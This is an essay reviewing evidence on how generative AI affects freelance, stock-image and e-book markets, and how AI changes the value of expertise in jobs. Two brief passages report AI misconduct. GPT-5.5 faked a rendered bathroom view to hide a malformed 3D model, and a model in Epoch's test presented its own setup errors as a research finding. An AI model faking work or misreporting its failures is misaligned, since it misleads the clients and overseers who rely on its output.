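Here D is the volume of AI content, β is how much the clutter bothers buyers, and η is a scaling factor. Because of the logarithm, the first thousand machine-made pictures on a site add more to the search cost than the next thousand. Whoever uploads a picture ignores the trouble it causes everyone else, so the market can produce too much. If β is high enough, cheaper AI leaves society worse off even though prices fall. Zhang and Zhang suggest taxing each AI item by the search cost it adds, or labelling verified human work so that buyers can avoid the clutter.

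The general point is sound, but part of the proof is wrong. In the proof, the most demanding buyers give up on the market. But everyone in the model pays the same search cost, and demanding buyers gain the most from any purchase, so they would be the last to leave. An appendix to the same paper gets this right, with the least demanding buyers leaving first. The search cost also can't affect whether a buyer prefers human or AI work, because he pays it either way.

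In practice, search costs probably fall more heavily on buyers who want human work. A magazine that will take any adequate picture can stop at the first one it finds, while a magazine that wants a particular kind of illustrator has to keep looking and check that they are a real person. In the numerical example, with the ceiling still at 0.5, the most demanding buyer gains only 0.045 more from human work than from AI, so a search cost of 0.05 on human work alone would end human sales even if AI did not improve.

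### How fast the ceiling is rising

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can complete real freelance jobs. Most of its 240 projects are past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

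An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work on each project with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge that the AI's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which the company released in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for the earlier Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

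Part of the rise reflects improvements in how the agents were run. At launch, they had a budget of up to $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had added a second agent to criticize the first one's drafts. A business could use the same methods, so the source of the improvement makes little difference to a freelancer's prospects.

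The 41.3% is the share of projects on which the ceiling is already at or above the level of the professional who did the job. It is not a point on the quality scale in the numerical example. It is too strict a measure of good-enough substitution because it ignores price. For example, the AI picture that forced down the illustrator's fee would count as a failure.

In other ways the index overstates what AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and made sure each brief contained everything needed. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which a real client doesn't have.

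Clients also cannot yet rely on another AI to check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a bathroom whose actual 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the model to notice the problem.

AI success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals more hours, so long projects were no safer for human workers than short ones. Current models finished some digital art and coding in minutes but couldn't reliably transcribe music. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes the newest model as often expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. AI capability therefore isn't rising evenly through the labour market, and the hours a job takes are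 a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

### Cost near the ceiling, and work inside a firm

The nearly flat cost line in Zhang and Zhang's model suits a single picture or paragraph better than a whole project. A $150 budget is not much below the $200 median price of the human work, although many projects use less than this cap. Anthropic cut its price per token (a word or piece of a word) by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but the French trade publication LeMagIT found in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) that Fable 5.2 does well only at its high effort setting, where it is very expensive.

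*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best model is already not worth its price for many tasks. Buyers of routine work will often use a cheaper, less capable one. This weakens the step in Zhang and Zhang's argument where everyone who uses AI produces at the highest quality available, and leaves some room for human work that the best model could match, but not cheaply.

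AI looks less capable in tests on office work than in the freelance projects. The research organization Epoch AI gave models its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and marked the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements, but that every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision. One model set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

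An output that meets 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the labour, because somebody has to find and fix the faults. Once most outputs are acceptable at the first attempt, that labour is no longer needed. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 had reached this point, and Epoch now partly automates the step in its daily work. A worker's scarcity rent could therefore last through years of improving scores and then fall quickly.

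Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these more capable models didn't meet Epoch's employee standard either. The contrast with the 41.3% on freelance projects probably has much to do with context. A freelance project in the index comes with a complete brief, whereas Epoch's models had to gather context and infer the house style from examples. If that explanation is right, a freelance illustrator who works from written briefs is easier to replace than an equally skilled one on a magazine's staff who already knows what the editor will reject.

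## Markets where AI output already competes with human work

Freelance platforms, image libraries and online bookshops sell finished work, one piece at a time, to buyers who can switch to AI without firing anyone. If cheap, adequate AI output takes business from people, it should do so here first. It has done so mostly by reducing their sales, with a much less visible effect on prices. None of the main studies shows mid-range sellers losing more than both the best and the cheapest, although few of the studies could have detected that pattern.

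### Fewer freelance jobs

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork. It measured how work changed for writers, editors and proofreaders after ChatGPT's release, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations such as data entry. It did the same for designers and artists after the image models DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

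Other researchers counted the jobs clients posted. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) compared posts for writing and coding with posts for work that relies on manual skills. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than three million posts into 116 skill groups and labelled each as replaceable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected.

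In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and ranked their lines of work by AI exposure, from photography, which had almost none, to translation, which had the most.

| Study | Market and period | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Writing against less affected work | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
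| Hui and colleagues | Same | Design and art against less affected work | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | A large platform, July 2021 to July 2023 | Writing and coding against manual-intensive work | Posts −21% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Same | Image creation against manual-intensive work | Posts −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | A large platform, January 2021 to September 2023 | Replaceable against unaffected skills | Posts −25% |
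| Siddiq and Zhang | Upwork, January 2021 to March 2026 | Most exposed against unexposed work | Contracts −7% |

Much of the gap between the 2% and the far larger falls in other early results comes from how Hui and colleagues count. Most freelancers get no work in most months. To include those months, the researchers use a scale that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros, and on that scale a loss looks small if the people who suffer it seldom had work anyway. Their own breakdown is easier to interpret. A writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did get work took 4.7% fewer jobs, which together imply a fall of roughly 14% in jobs. Siddiq and Zhang's scale has a similar bias, so their 7% is probably too low as well.

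The 25% gap overstates the fall in posts for replaceable skills, which was only 7% in absolute terms. The rest of the gap came from growth in other work. Within the replaceable group, posts for "About Us" pages fell by 59% and posts for property descriptions and other real-estate writing by 52%, relative to unaffected work. Posts for machine learning rose by 24%, and posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. The losses were mainly in jobs lasting up to three weeks.

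Hui and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Google's machine translation had already reduced translators' employment before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, job posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23% relative to unaffected work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that found freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average, while technical freelancers gained.

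These early losses have persisted. In the year to March 2026, the contract shortfall in the most exposed work was 9.6% by Siddiq and Zhang's measure, compared with an average of 7.0% since ChatGPT's release. By then, AI had improved greatly since 2023, and clients had had three years to learn how to use it.

### Lost work and lower prices

The barbell account is mostly about workers who keep their jobs but lose scarcity rent, and so charge less for their work. The early Upwork data mainly show freelancers selling less work. Among writers with at least one job in a month, the number of jobs fell by 4.7% and earnings by 5.1%, so average pay per job hardly changed. The earnings estimate is imprecise, but Hui and colleagues also found that the stronger freelancers, who charged more, did not significantly lower their prices.

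The average price clients pay can fall without anyone cutting their rate if work shifts to cheaper freelancers. Suppose two translators each sell ten hours a month, one at $60 an hour and the other at $30. If the first drops to six hours and the second rises to twelve, clients pay an average of $40 an hour instead of $45. Siddiq and Zhang found such a shift in the work most exposed to AI. In the year to March 2026, demand for more expensive freelancers in that work fell by about 8% relative to demand for cheaper ones, compared with unexposed work. They saw each person's posted rate only at the end of the period, so they can't tell how many people also cut their rates.

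The fee for a job can also fall while the hourly rate stays the same. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that when clients use the same AI tools as the workers, the price comes to be based on the faster time. If a writer charges $20 an hour and now needs four hours instead of ten, her fee would fall from $200 to $80. She is no worse off if she can sell the other six hours, but that is harder when clients are posting fewer jobs. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that researchers should collect data on fees for finished work, which most of these studies lack.

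Whether sellers cut their prices also affects how their losses compare with buyers' gains. If the magazine illustrator cuts her fee to $460, the magazine gains the $140 she loses. If she holds out for $600 and the magazine uses the model instead, she loses her whole scarcity rent of $350, while the magazine still gains only $140. Nobody gains the other $210, which is lost because the magazine settles for a worse picture when the illustrator could have profitably supplied a better one at a lower fee.

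The freelance studies measure sellers' losses but not buyers' gains, and they cover only income earned on the platform, so they can't establish whether freelancers' losses exceed clients' savings. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a later Brookings summary of their work, Hui and his co-authors cite evidence that machine translation on eBay increased international trade and benefited consumers. Many of those buyers would never have hired a translator, so their gains did not come at translators' expense.

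### Whether a good track record helped

Hui's paper offers only "suggestive evidence" that top freelancers suffered disproportionately, but many people have repeated the claim that the best freelancers lost the most. An INFORMS press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, quotes Hui as saying that high-quality freelancers "are losing out more than anyone else". In *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) conclude that "Skill was no shield", although they first make the more careful claim that the most experienced freelancers were hit at least as hard as everyone else.

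Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of earlier work, success rate, hourly rate and whether Upwork had given them a "Top Rated" badge. On most of these measures, stronger freelancers appeared to lose more, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, especially for income. They also write that each extra 1% of past earnings was associated with a further 1.7% fall in writers' monthly income. That can't be right as stated, because a writer with twice the average past earnings would then lose more than her entire income. The 1.7% fall more plausibly corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in past earnings, which would make the effect modest.

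The choice of scale also affects this comparison. Suppose an established writer finds work in 30% of months and a newcomer in 5%, and both rates fall by a tenth. The established writer loses three percentage points and the newcomer half a point. On a scale that reflects percentage-point changes, the established writer's loss looks much larger, although the proportional loss is the same. The published comparison therefore supports the claim that good freelancers lost work, but it can't show whether they lost a larger or smaller share of it than others did.

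For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang trained a statistical model to predict a freelancer's contracts from her self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and price. They measured how much each contributed. In the most exposed work, the contribution of the first three fell by a combined 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Self-descriptions might matter less because anybody can now write a good one with ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why degrees and past client ratings also became less predictive.

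The study also split freelancers into halves according to how much these signals had helped them before ChatGPT. In the most exposed work, the stronger half's demand advantage shrank by about 6%, and by about 10% in the final year. Some of this may again come from the scale, because the stronger half had far more contracts to lose. The shift towards cheaper sellers is better evidence that clients now see freelancers as more interchangeable. High prices and strong profiles had a correlation of only 0.07 in this sample, so one result doesn't simply repeat the other.

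### Looking for the middle

If AI were hollowing out the middle of the market on Upwork, sellers of average quality would lose more than both the best sellers and the cheapest ones. A shift from expensive sellers to cheap ones is a different pattern. Comparing the top half of sellers with the bottom half can't reveal a hollowed-out middle, because each half contains part of the middle. Hui and colleagues' method can't reveal it either, because it tests whether losses rise or fall steadily with past success.

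Teutloff and colleagues come closest to testing whether AI hurts mid-level freelancers most. Clients on the platform they studied mark each post as suitable for a novice, an intermediate freelancer or a veteran. In work that AI can replace, the number of posts fell by similar amounts at all three levels. In work that AI complements, the number of posts for novices fell. This is evidence against a larger loss in the middle, though the study classifies jobs by the experience clients asked for, not by the quality of the freelancers who did them.

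Teutloff and colleagues also describe a study of designers on a crowdsourcing site. When image generators arrived, the weaker designers left the market and the more capable ones moved to complex tasks. That resembles part of the quality-gap model, in which the least skilled leave and the most skilled keep working by hand, but the loss here is at the bottom of the skill range rather than in the middle.

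Both Upwork studies also miss freelancers who closed their accounts, because they started from profiles that were still visible at the end of the period. If average freelancers were the most likely to do so, the data would hide the losses that the barbell account predicts. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes in its review of this research that falling demand caused some workers to withdraw. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) points out that such exits can ease the pressure on those who stay. However, the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci and colleagues, reports that the fall in posts still left freelancers in its data with more competition.

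### Images

Image libraries are the clearest case of human work losing ground. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, summarize three studies. Generative AI brought more sellers and more variety to a large stock-image marketplace, but sharply displaced images made without it. On Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, established artists produced less after text-to-image models appeared. Stock-image creators also cut their output when they learned that AI companies had trained on their pictures, though this was not necessarily a reaction to competition.

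These results measure how much people produce or sell, but don't show whether artists earned less per picture or whether average artists fared worse than very good ones. The magazine illustrator's position also differs somewhat from a stock-image seller's, because an editor commissions her to illustrate a particular article, whereas a stock picture has to suit many buyers and seldom depends on who made it.

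### Books

Reimers and Waldfogel studied about ten million e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases rose from around 100,000 to more than 300,000. Using 1,000-word samples and an AI detector, they estimate that the share of new books containing AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than 60% at times in 2025. They measure a book's popularity by its number of ratings, which tracks sales reasonably well.

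Books with AI text attracted about 61% fewer ratings than comparable human-written ones. Much of that gap arises because inexperienced and previously less successful authors use AI more. Between books written with and without AI by the same author, the gap was 35% to 40% as large.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured what the surge in new books added for readers by comparing books at fixed places in the monthly rankings. The top 200 new books in a category were no more popular where releases had grown quickly, but books further down were. AI thus supplied more moderately popular books but no better bestsellers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 gain is small for a technology involved in more than half of that year's new books, and some of it comes from lower prices.

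This is also the best available evidence on whether the middle has emptied. The number of new human-written books at each level of popularity stayed similar from 2022 to 2025, so no gap opened between the obscure ones and the hits. Authors who had started before language models published more after 2023. But they may not have earned more, since an author whose books each bring in less may write extra ones to compensate.

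In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the novels to daily Amazon sales. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles selling grew 19.2-fold but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

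That headline comparison exaggerates the damage. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and would have grown even if authors had released the same number of books every month. It also accumulates older titles, which usually sell less than new ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' better test compares what each book earned up to 90 days after release. Between the 2023 and 2025 cohorts, revenue per selling title fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI titles lowering the average can't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy and horror, where human-written books earned 35% more. AI reached that genre latest and least, which they take as a sign that AI caused the falls elsewhere. This is suggestive, but a single genre is a weak control group, and revenue per book rose in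 2024 before it fell.

The falling revenue appears to come mostly from authors selling fewer copies of each title, not from price cuts. Unit sales grew 7.3-fold, less than total revenue did, so readers paid about a fifth more per copy at the end than at the start.

Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but 10% of its top-selling 5%, which fits Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that AI adds little at the very top. A few still did extremely well, including one that brought in $643,000, before Amazon's commission, from about 80,000 copies. Neither study reports whether the incomes of mid-selling human authors fell more than those of bestselling or barely selling ones.

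The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Reimers and Waldfogel show that established authors kept publishing and that readers kept finding human-written books. Chakrabarty and colleagues show that self-published novelists, who write in some of the easiest genres to imitate, earned less from a typical new book. Both findings can be true if authors respond to lower earnings by writing more, or if earnings fell only for the kind of book Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled.

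### How far these markets resemble ordinary jobs

Upwork is a small and unusual part of the labour market. The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' study started a job every two or three months and earned around $200 a month on the platform. Clients buy a defined piece of work and can decide each time whether to hire anyone. An employer replacing a paralegal has to deal with her contract, the loss of her knowledge of the firm, and the many tasks she does besides summarizing documents.

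Employers can also keep a worker on by changing the job, an option that a client who needs only a product description doesn't have with a copywriter. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) scored 9.4 million US job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025 for AI exposure. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for about 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%.

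For these reasons, the freelance losses are a poor forecast of losses in salaried work, and probably too high for the same period. They may not mean that people are doing less work overall. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI makes firms' own junior staff more productive, so firms need fewer novice freelancers. In that case, some of the money firms stopped spending on Upwork went to their own employees.

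The speed of adjustment doesn't determine where it ends. Contracts and firm-specific knowledge can protect a salaried worker for years, but a firm reluctant to dismiss its translators can still decline to replace those who retire. Most of the freelance evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, when AI could do far less of a freelancer's work than it can now. Even Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, before the release of the models that now match professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

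## How AI changes the value of expertise

Clients buying the most AI-exposed work on Upwork came to treat freelancers as more interchangeable, even though AI presumably helped many of them work faster. The barbell account's second premise requires workers to become more productive and easier to replace at the same time.

### More productive and less scarce

Suppose a paralegal with eight years' experience summarizes 10 bundles of documents a week. A newcomer costs the law firm $600 a week and summarizes four, which works out at $150 a bundle. The firm will therefore pay the experienced paralegal up to $1,500 a week. With AI, she summarizes 14 bundles a week and the newcomer 12. The newcomer now costs the firm $50 a bundle, so the most it will pay the experienced paralegal falls by more than half, to $700, even though her output has risen by 40%.

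limit on her pay = newcomer's pay × (her output ÷ newcomer's output)

The ratio in brackets has fallen from 2.5 to about 1.2. If AI had instead raised her output to 20 bundles and the newcomer's to only five, the ratio would have risen to 4 and her limit to $2,400. Her pay can therefore rise or fall when AI makes her more productive.

The argument also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the firm can find plenty of newcomers at $600 and may legally use them. The second is that cheaper summaries don't lead law firms to order so many more that newcomers become scarce too. If competition for newcomers pushed their pay up to $900, the experienced paralegal's limit would be $1,050. The third is that she does nothing valuable that a newcomer with AI can't. If she alone knew which documents would matter in court, and the firm would pay $500 a week for that knowledge, her limit would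 be $1,200.

McGurk and Khachaturov's reasoning is valid when all three assumptions hold. How often they hold depends largely on which parts of a job AI takes over.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the median guard earned $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380, according to a lecture by Autor and Thompson (2024), *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* Most adults could start work as a crossing guard immediately, but few could direct aircraft.

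In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson apply the same idea to the tasks within a job. Expert tasks are those that need the most training, and inexpert tasks are those that most people could do. Anybody in the job has to do all of its tasks, so the expert ones keep other people out. The effect of automation then depends on which tasks go:

1. If machines take the inexpert tasks, the people in the job spend more of their time on difficult work. Fewer people qualify, and pay rises.
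2. If machines take the expert tasks, people with less training can do what remains. More people enter, and pay tends to fall.

Computers took over the less expert tasks of accounting clerks and the more expert tasks of inventory clerks. Both jobs were full of the rule-based tasks that computers are good at, so both would have received similar scores for exposure to automation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
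|---|---|---|
| Tasks computers took over | Mostly inexpert: filing, arithmetic, basic bookkeeping | Mostly expert: tracking stock, calculating prices |
| Tasks left for people | Solving problems, reconciling difficult accounts | Counting, weighing and stocking goods |
| US employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Typical real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

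In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. By 2018, the number of inventory clerks had nearly tripled, and they earned about a third less than accounting clerks. This is close to what McGurk and Khachaturov expect in the trough.

Other explanations could account for some of this. Autor and Thompson assume that customers buy much more of an occupation's output when it gets cheaper. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Online retail created many warehouse jobs, which helps explain the growth in inventory clerks. But growing demand would normally raise pay, so the fall in inventory clerks' pay fits better with the job having become easier to enter. Weaker bargaining power, which Bivens and Zipperer emphasize, could also have contributed.

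Autor and Thompson compared official US job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations, using a language-processing method to identify which tasks had been dropped, kept or added. They rated a task as requiring more expertise if its description used rare words specific to a field, such as engineering or plumbing terms.

*Beyond Job Displacement* reports that occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise pay 16% to 31% more, after allowing for education and type of occupation. An occupation one standard deviation above the average requires more expertise than about five-sixths of occupations. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%. Employment fell in occupations where these requirements rose and grew in those where they fell.

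The number of tasks has a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, but their pay did not clearly fall. So a count of the tasks AI can do may help predict future employment but still be a poor guide to wages.

Autor and Thompson also used the 1977 descriptions alone to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if every routine task disappeared. Their calculation predicted which occupations would gain or lose pay over the next four decades. This result helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine work without consistently lowering its wages.

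The vocabulary measure can miss expertise described in ordinary words. "Persuade the client to change her mind" contains no technical words, but few people do it well. The study also compares occupations that differed in other ways, so it can't establish cause as firmly as an experiment could. I still give it considerable weight because its theory predicts opposite movements in pay and employment, which few rival theories do.

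### A programmer's job, task by task

The same task can be expert work in one job and inexpert work in another. Proofreading, for example, is a chore for a professor but a large part of what an editorial assistant is paid to do. Autor and Thompson apply this idea to software engineering, where the same AI tools affect senior and junior engineers differently.

| Task | For a senior engineer | For a junior engineer | Does AI take it over? |
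|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code and looking up syntax | Inexpert | Expert | Yes |
| Routine debugging | Inexpert | Expert | Mostly |
| Writing working code to a clear specification | Inexpert | Expert, and the main reason to hire one | Mostly |
| Designing a large system | Expert | Rarely part of the job | Partly |
| Knowing what the software is for | Shared with colleagues | Shared with colleagues | No |

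Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers to concentrate on design and probably earn more. AI does the work that justified junior engineers' pay, so the framework predicts lower entry-level wages and possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but have little technical training enter the field.

The prediction of more jobs depends on people in the occupation having to do the remaining tasks. Inventory clerks were still needed because goods had to be counted and moved. The same is doubtful for junior programmers, because if AI writes the code, a senior engineer can write the specification herself, and a marketing manager who knows what he wants can build a simple tool without becoming a programmer.

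Magazine illustrators face the same problem when AI takes over drawing, their expert task, and the art director does the rest in an hour at his desk. Less-skilled illustrators don't enter the trade, because the magazine now does the work in-house. Pay and employment can then both fall, which is closer to what happened in freelance markets than to what happened to inventory clerks.

Senior pay is also less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on AI staying weak at design. Trends can also reverse when machines take over a different kind of task. Amazon's inventory systems first removed the thinking from warehouse work, and Autor and Thompson expect its robots to remove much of the lifting, which could leave fewer jobs but make them more technical and better paid.

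### Experiments in which weaker workers gained most

The most the paralegal can be paid depends on how much AI helps her compared with a newcomer. Two experiments measured something close to this, and both found that AI narrowed the gap.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. Between the tasks, they gave half of them, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and people who had done badly on the first task improved most.

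In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents could ignore. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents, while the most experienced and most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

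The AI assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so it passed on some of what they knew to the other agents. The argument that AI makes workers more productive but their expertise less scarce looks strong here, because an experienced agent's advantage had largely been knowing what to say, and the company could now supply that knowledge to a recruit.

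Autor and Thompson interpret the result as faster learning, which sounds better for novices, but they doubt that the partnership between humans and AI will last. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly beat either alone, until computers improved and human help became unnecessary. Autor and Thompson suggest that customer service may be going the same way.

### Experiments in which stronger workers gained more

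Fewer experiments have found that AI helps stronger performers more, but one of them measured business results over several months. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan small-business owners for five months and gave a random group of them an AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. Compared with similar owners without it, those who had been doing well did about 15% better, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

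AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers when its output is nearly the finished product, and can widen it when the worker has to choose a problem, judge the answer or act on it. A customer-support agent can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, but a business owner who asks AI for advice has to decide which suggestion suits the business and then carry it out.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with management consultants, shows how much harm poor judgment can do. GPT-4 helped weaker consultants more than stronger ones on tasks it handled well. But on a problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

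Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, turn this distinction into a model. A worker improves a product step by step until she fails to see anything else worth improving. If she spots another improvement with probability γ each time, and each is worth M after her costs, then

expected total value = M × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

AI substitutes for skill in carrying out improvements, which narrows the differences in M between workers. AI doesn't supply γ, which the paper calls opportunity judgment. Suppose M is $100 for everyone. A worker with γ = 0.5 produces $100 of value, and one with γ = 0.9 produces $900. If AI raises M to $150, they produce $150 and $1,350, so the gap between them grows from $800 to $1,200.

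Agrawal and colleagues therefore suggest that inequality may first fall, as AI replaces skill in execution, and later rise, as differences in judgment matter more. But in this simple version, the person with better judgment still produces nine times as much as the other, so the gap widens in dollars but not in proportion. The later rise also depends on AI not becoming good at spotting improvements itself.

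Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, puts the emphasis on checking. His model subtracts the cost of supervising AI from its benefits, and that cost is higher for people who know less about the subject. Setting aside a small constant, the formula is:

benefit from AI = maturity of AI × (maximum benefit − difficulty of checking ÷ worker's expertise)

On his scale, a senior worker with expertise of 0.70 gains 0.16, a worker at 0.54 gains nothing, and a junior at 0.15 loses 1.37. In his simulation, the ratio of expert to vulnerable workers' wages rises from 1.33 to 2.12 within ten years.

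That forecast makes the questionable assumption that as AI improves, checking its output gets harder as fast as the output gets more useful. The formula multiplies the whole bracket by the maturity of AI, so a novice never crosses the threshold just because AI has improved. But an AI that makes fewer mistakes may need less checking. The formula also can't describe customer support, where novices gained most.

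### Performance gaps and pay gaps

The writing and customer-support experiments measured how well people worked but not what employers would pay them afterwards, and a smaller performance gap is compatible with very different wages.

Suppose a novice resolves two problems an hour and earns $10, while an experienced agent resolves three and earns $15. With AI, the novice resolves 2.6 and the experienced agent still resolves three. If the company pays by results at the old rate, the novice's pay rises to $13 and the experienced agent still gets $15. If the company can hire plenty of novices at $10, the experienced agent is worth only about $11.50 to it. The experienced agent earns 15% more than the novice in both cases, but takes a pay cut only in the second. The company could also leave both wages unchanged and keep the whole gain.

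The barbell account depends on the second outcome. Experiments showing that AI can narrow the gap in output make that outcome more plausible, but they can't show how many novices are waiting to be hired or how employers set pay. The gap widened in the Kenyan study, which comes closer to measuring income because small-business owners live largely on their profits.

### Diagnosis by generalists and by AI

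Many people expect the best experts to be safe because they think AI is only adequate. Medicine offers a direct comparison between AI and experts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the company's study, published in *Science* in October, of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO.

The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or physician starts with limited information, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time until ready to name the disease. A separate language model holds the case file and releases only the information requested. This is harder than choosing an answer from a list, and closer to a doctor's work.

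Microsoft's diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83% of complex benchmark cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally pass the hardest cases to specialists or a team, so the first result can't show that AI beats the best human diagnosticians. The emergency cases are more relevant to a generalist's value because they resemble ordinary work, but the size of AI's lead on them depends on the test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a different study, in which an OpenAI model given patients' histories was right or nearly right in 67%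 of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. Neither comparison measured whether AI improved real patients' health.

Diagnosis is an expert task, so Autor and Thompson's framework predicts that physicians' pay may fall while nurse practitioners, who have less training, take on more of the work and earn more. But the law restricts who may diagnose and prescribe. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that licensing, as well as technology, determines how much expertise a job requires. A physician's licence can preserve her scarcity rent even after AI overtakes her at diagnosis, as long as regulators keep other people out.

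### Mathematicians, who have no licence to protect them

Research mathematics is a better test of what happens to elite expertise without legal protection, because anyone may publish a proof. In May 2026 an AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

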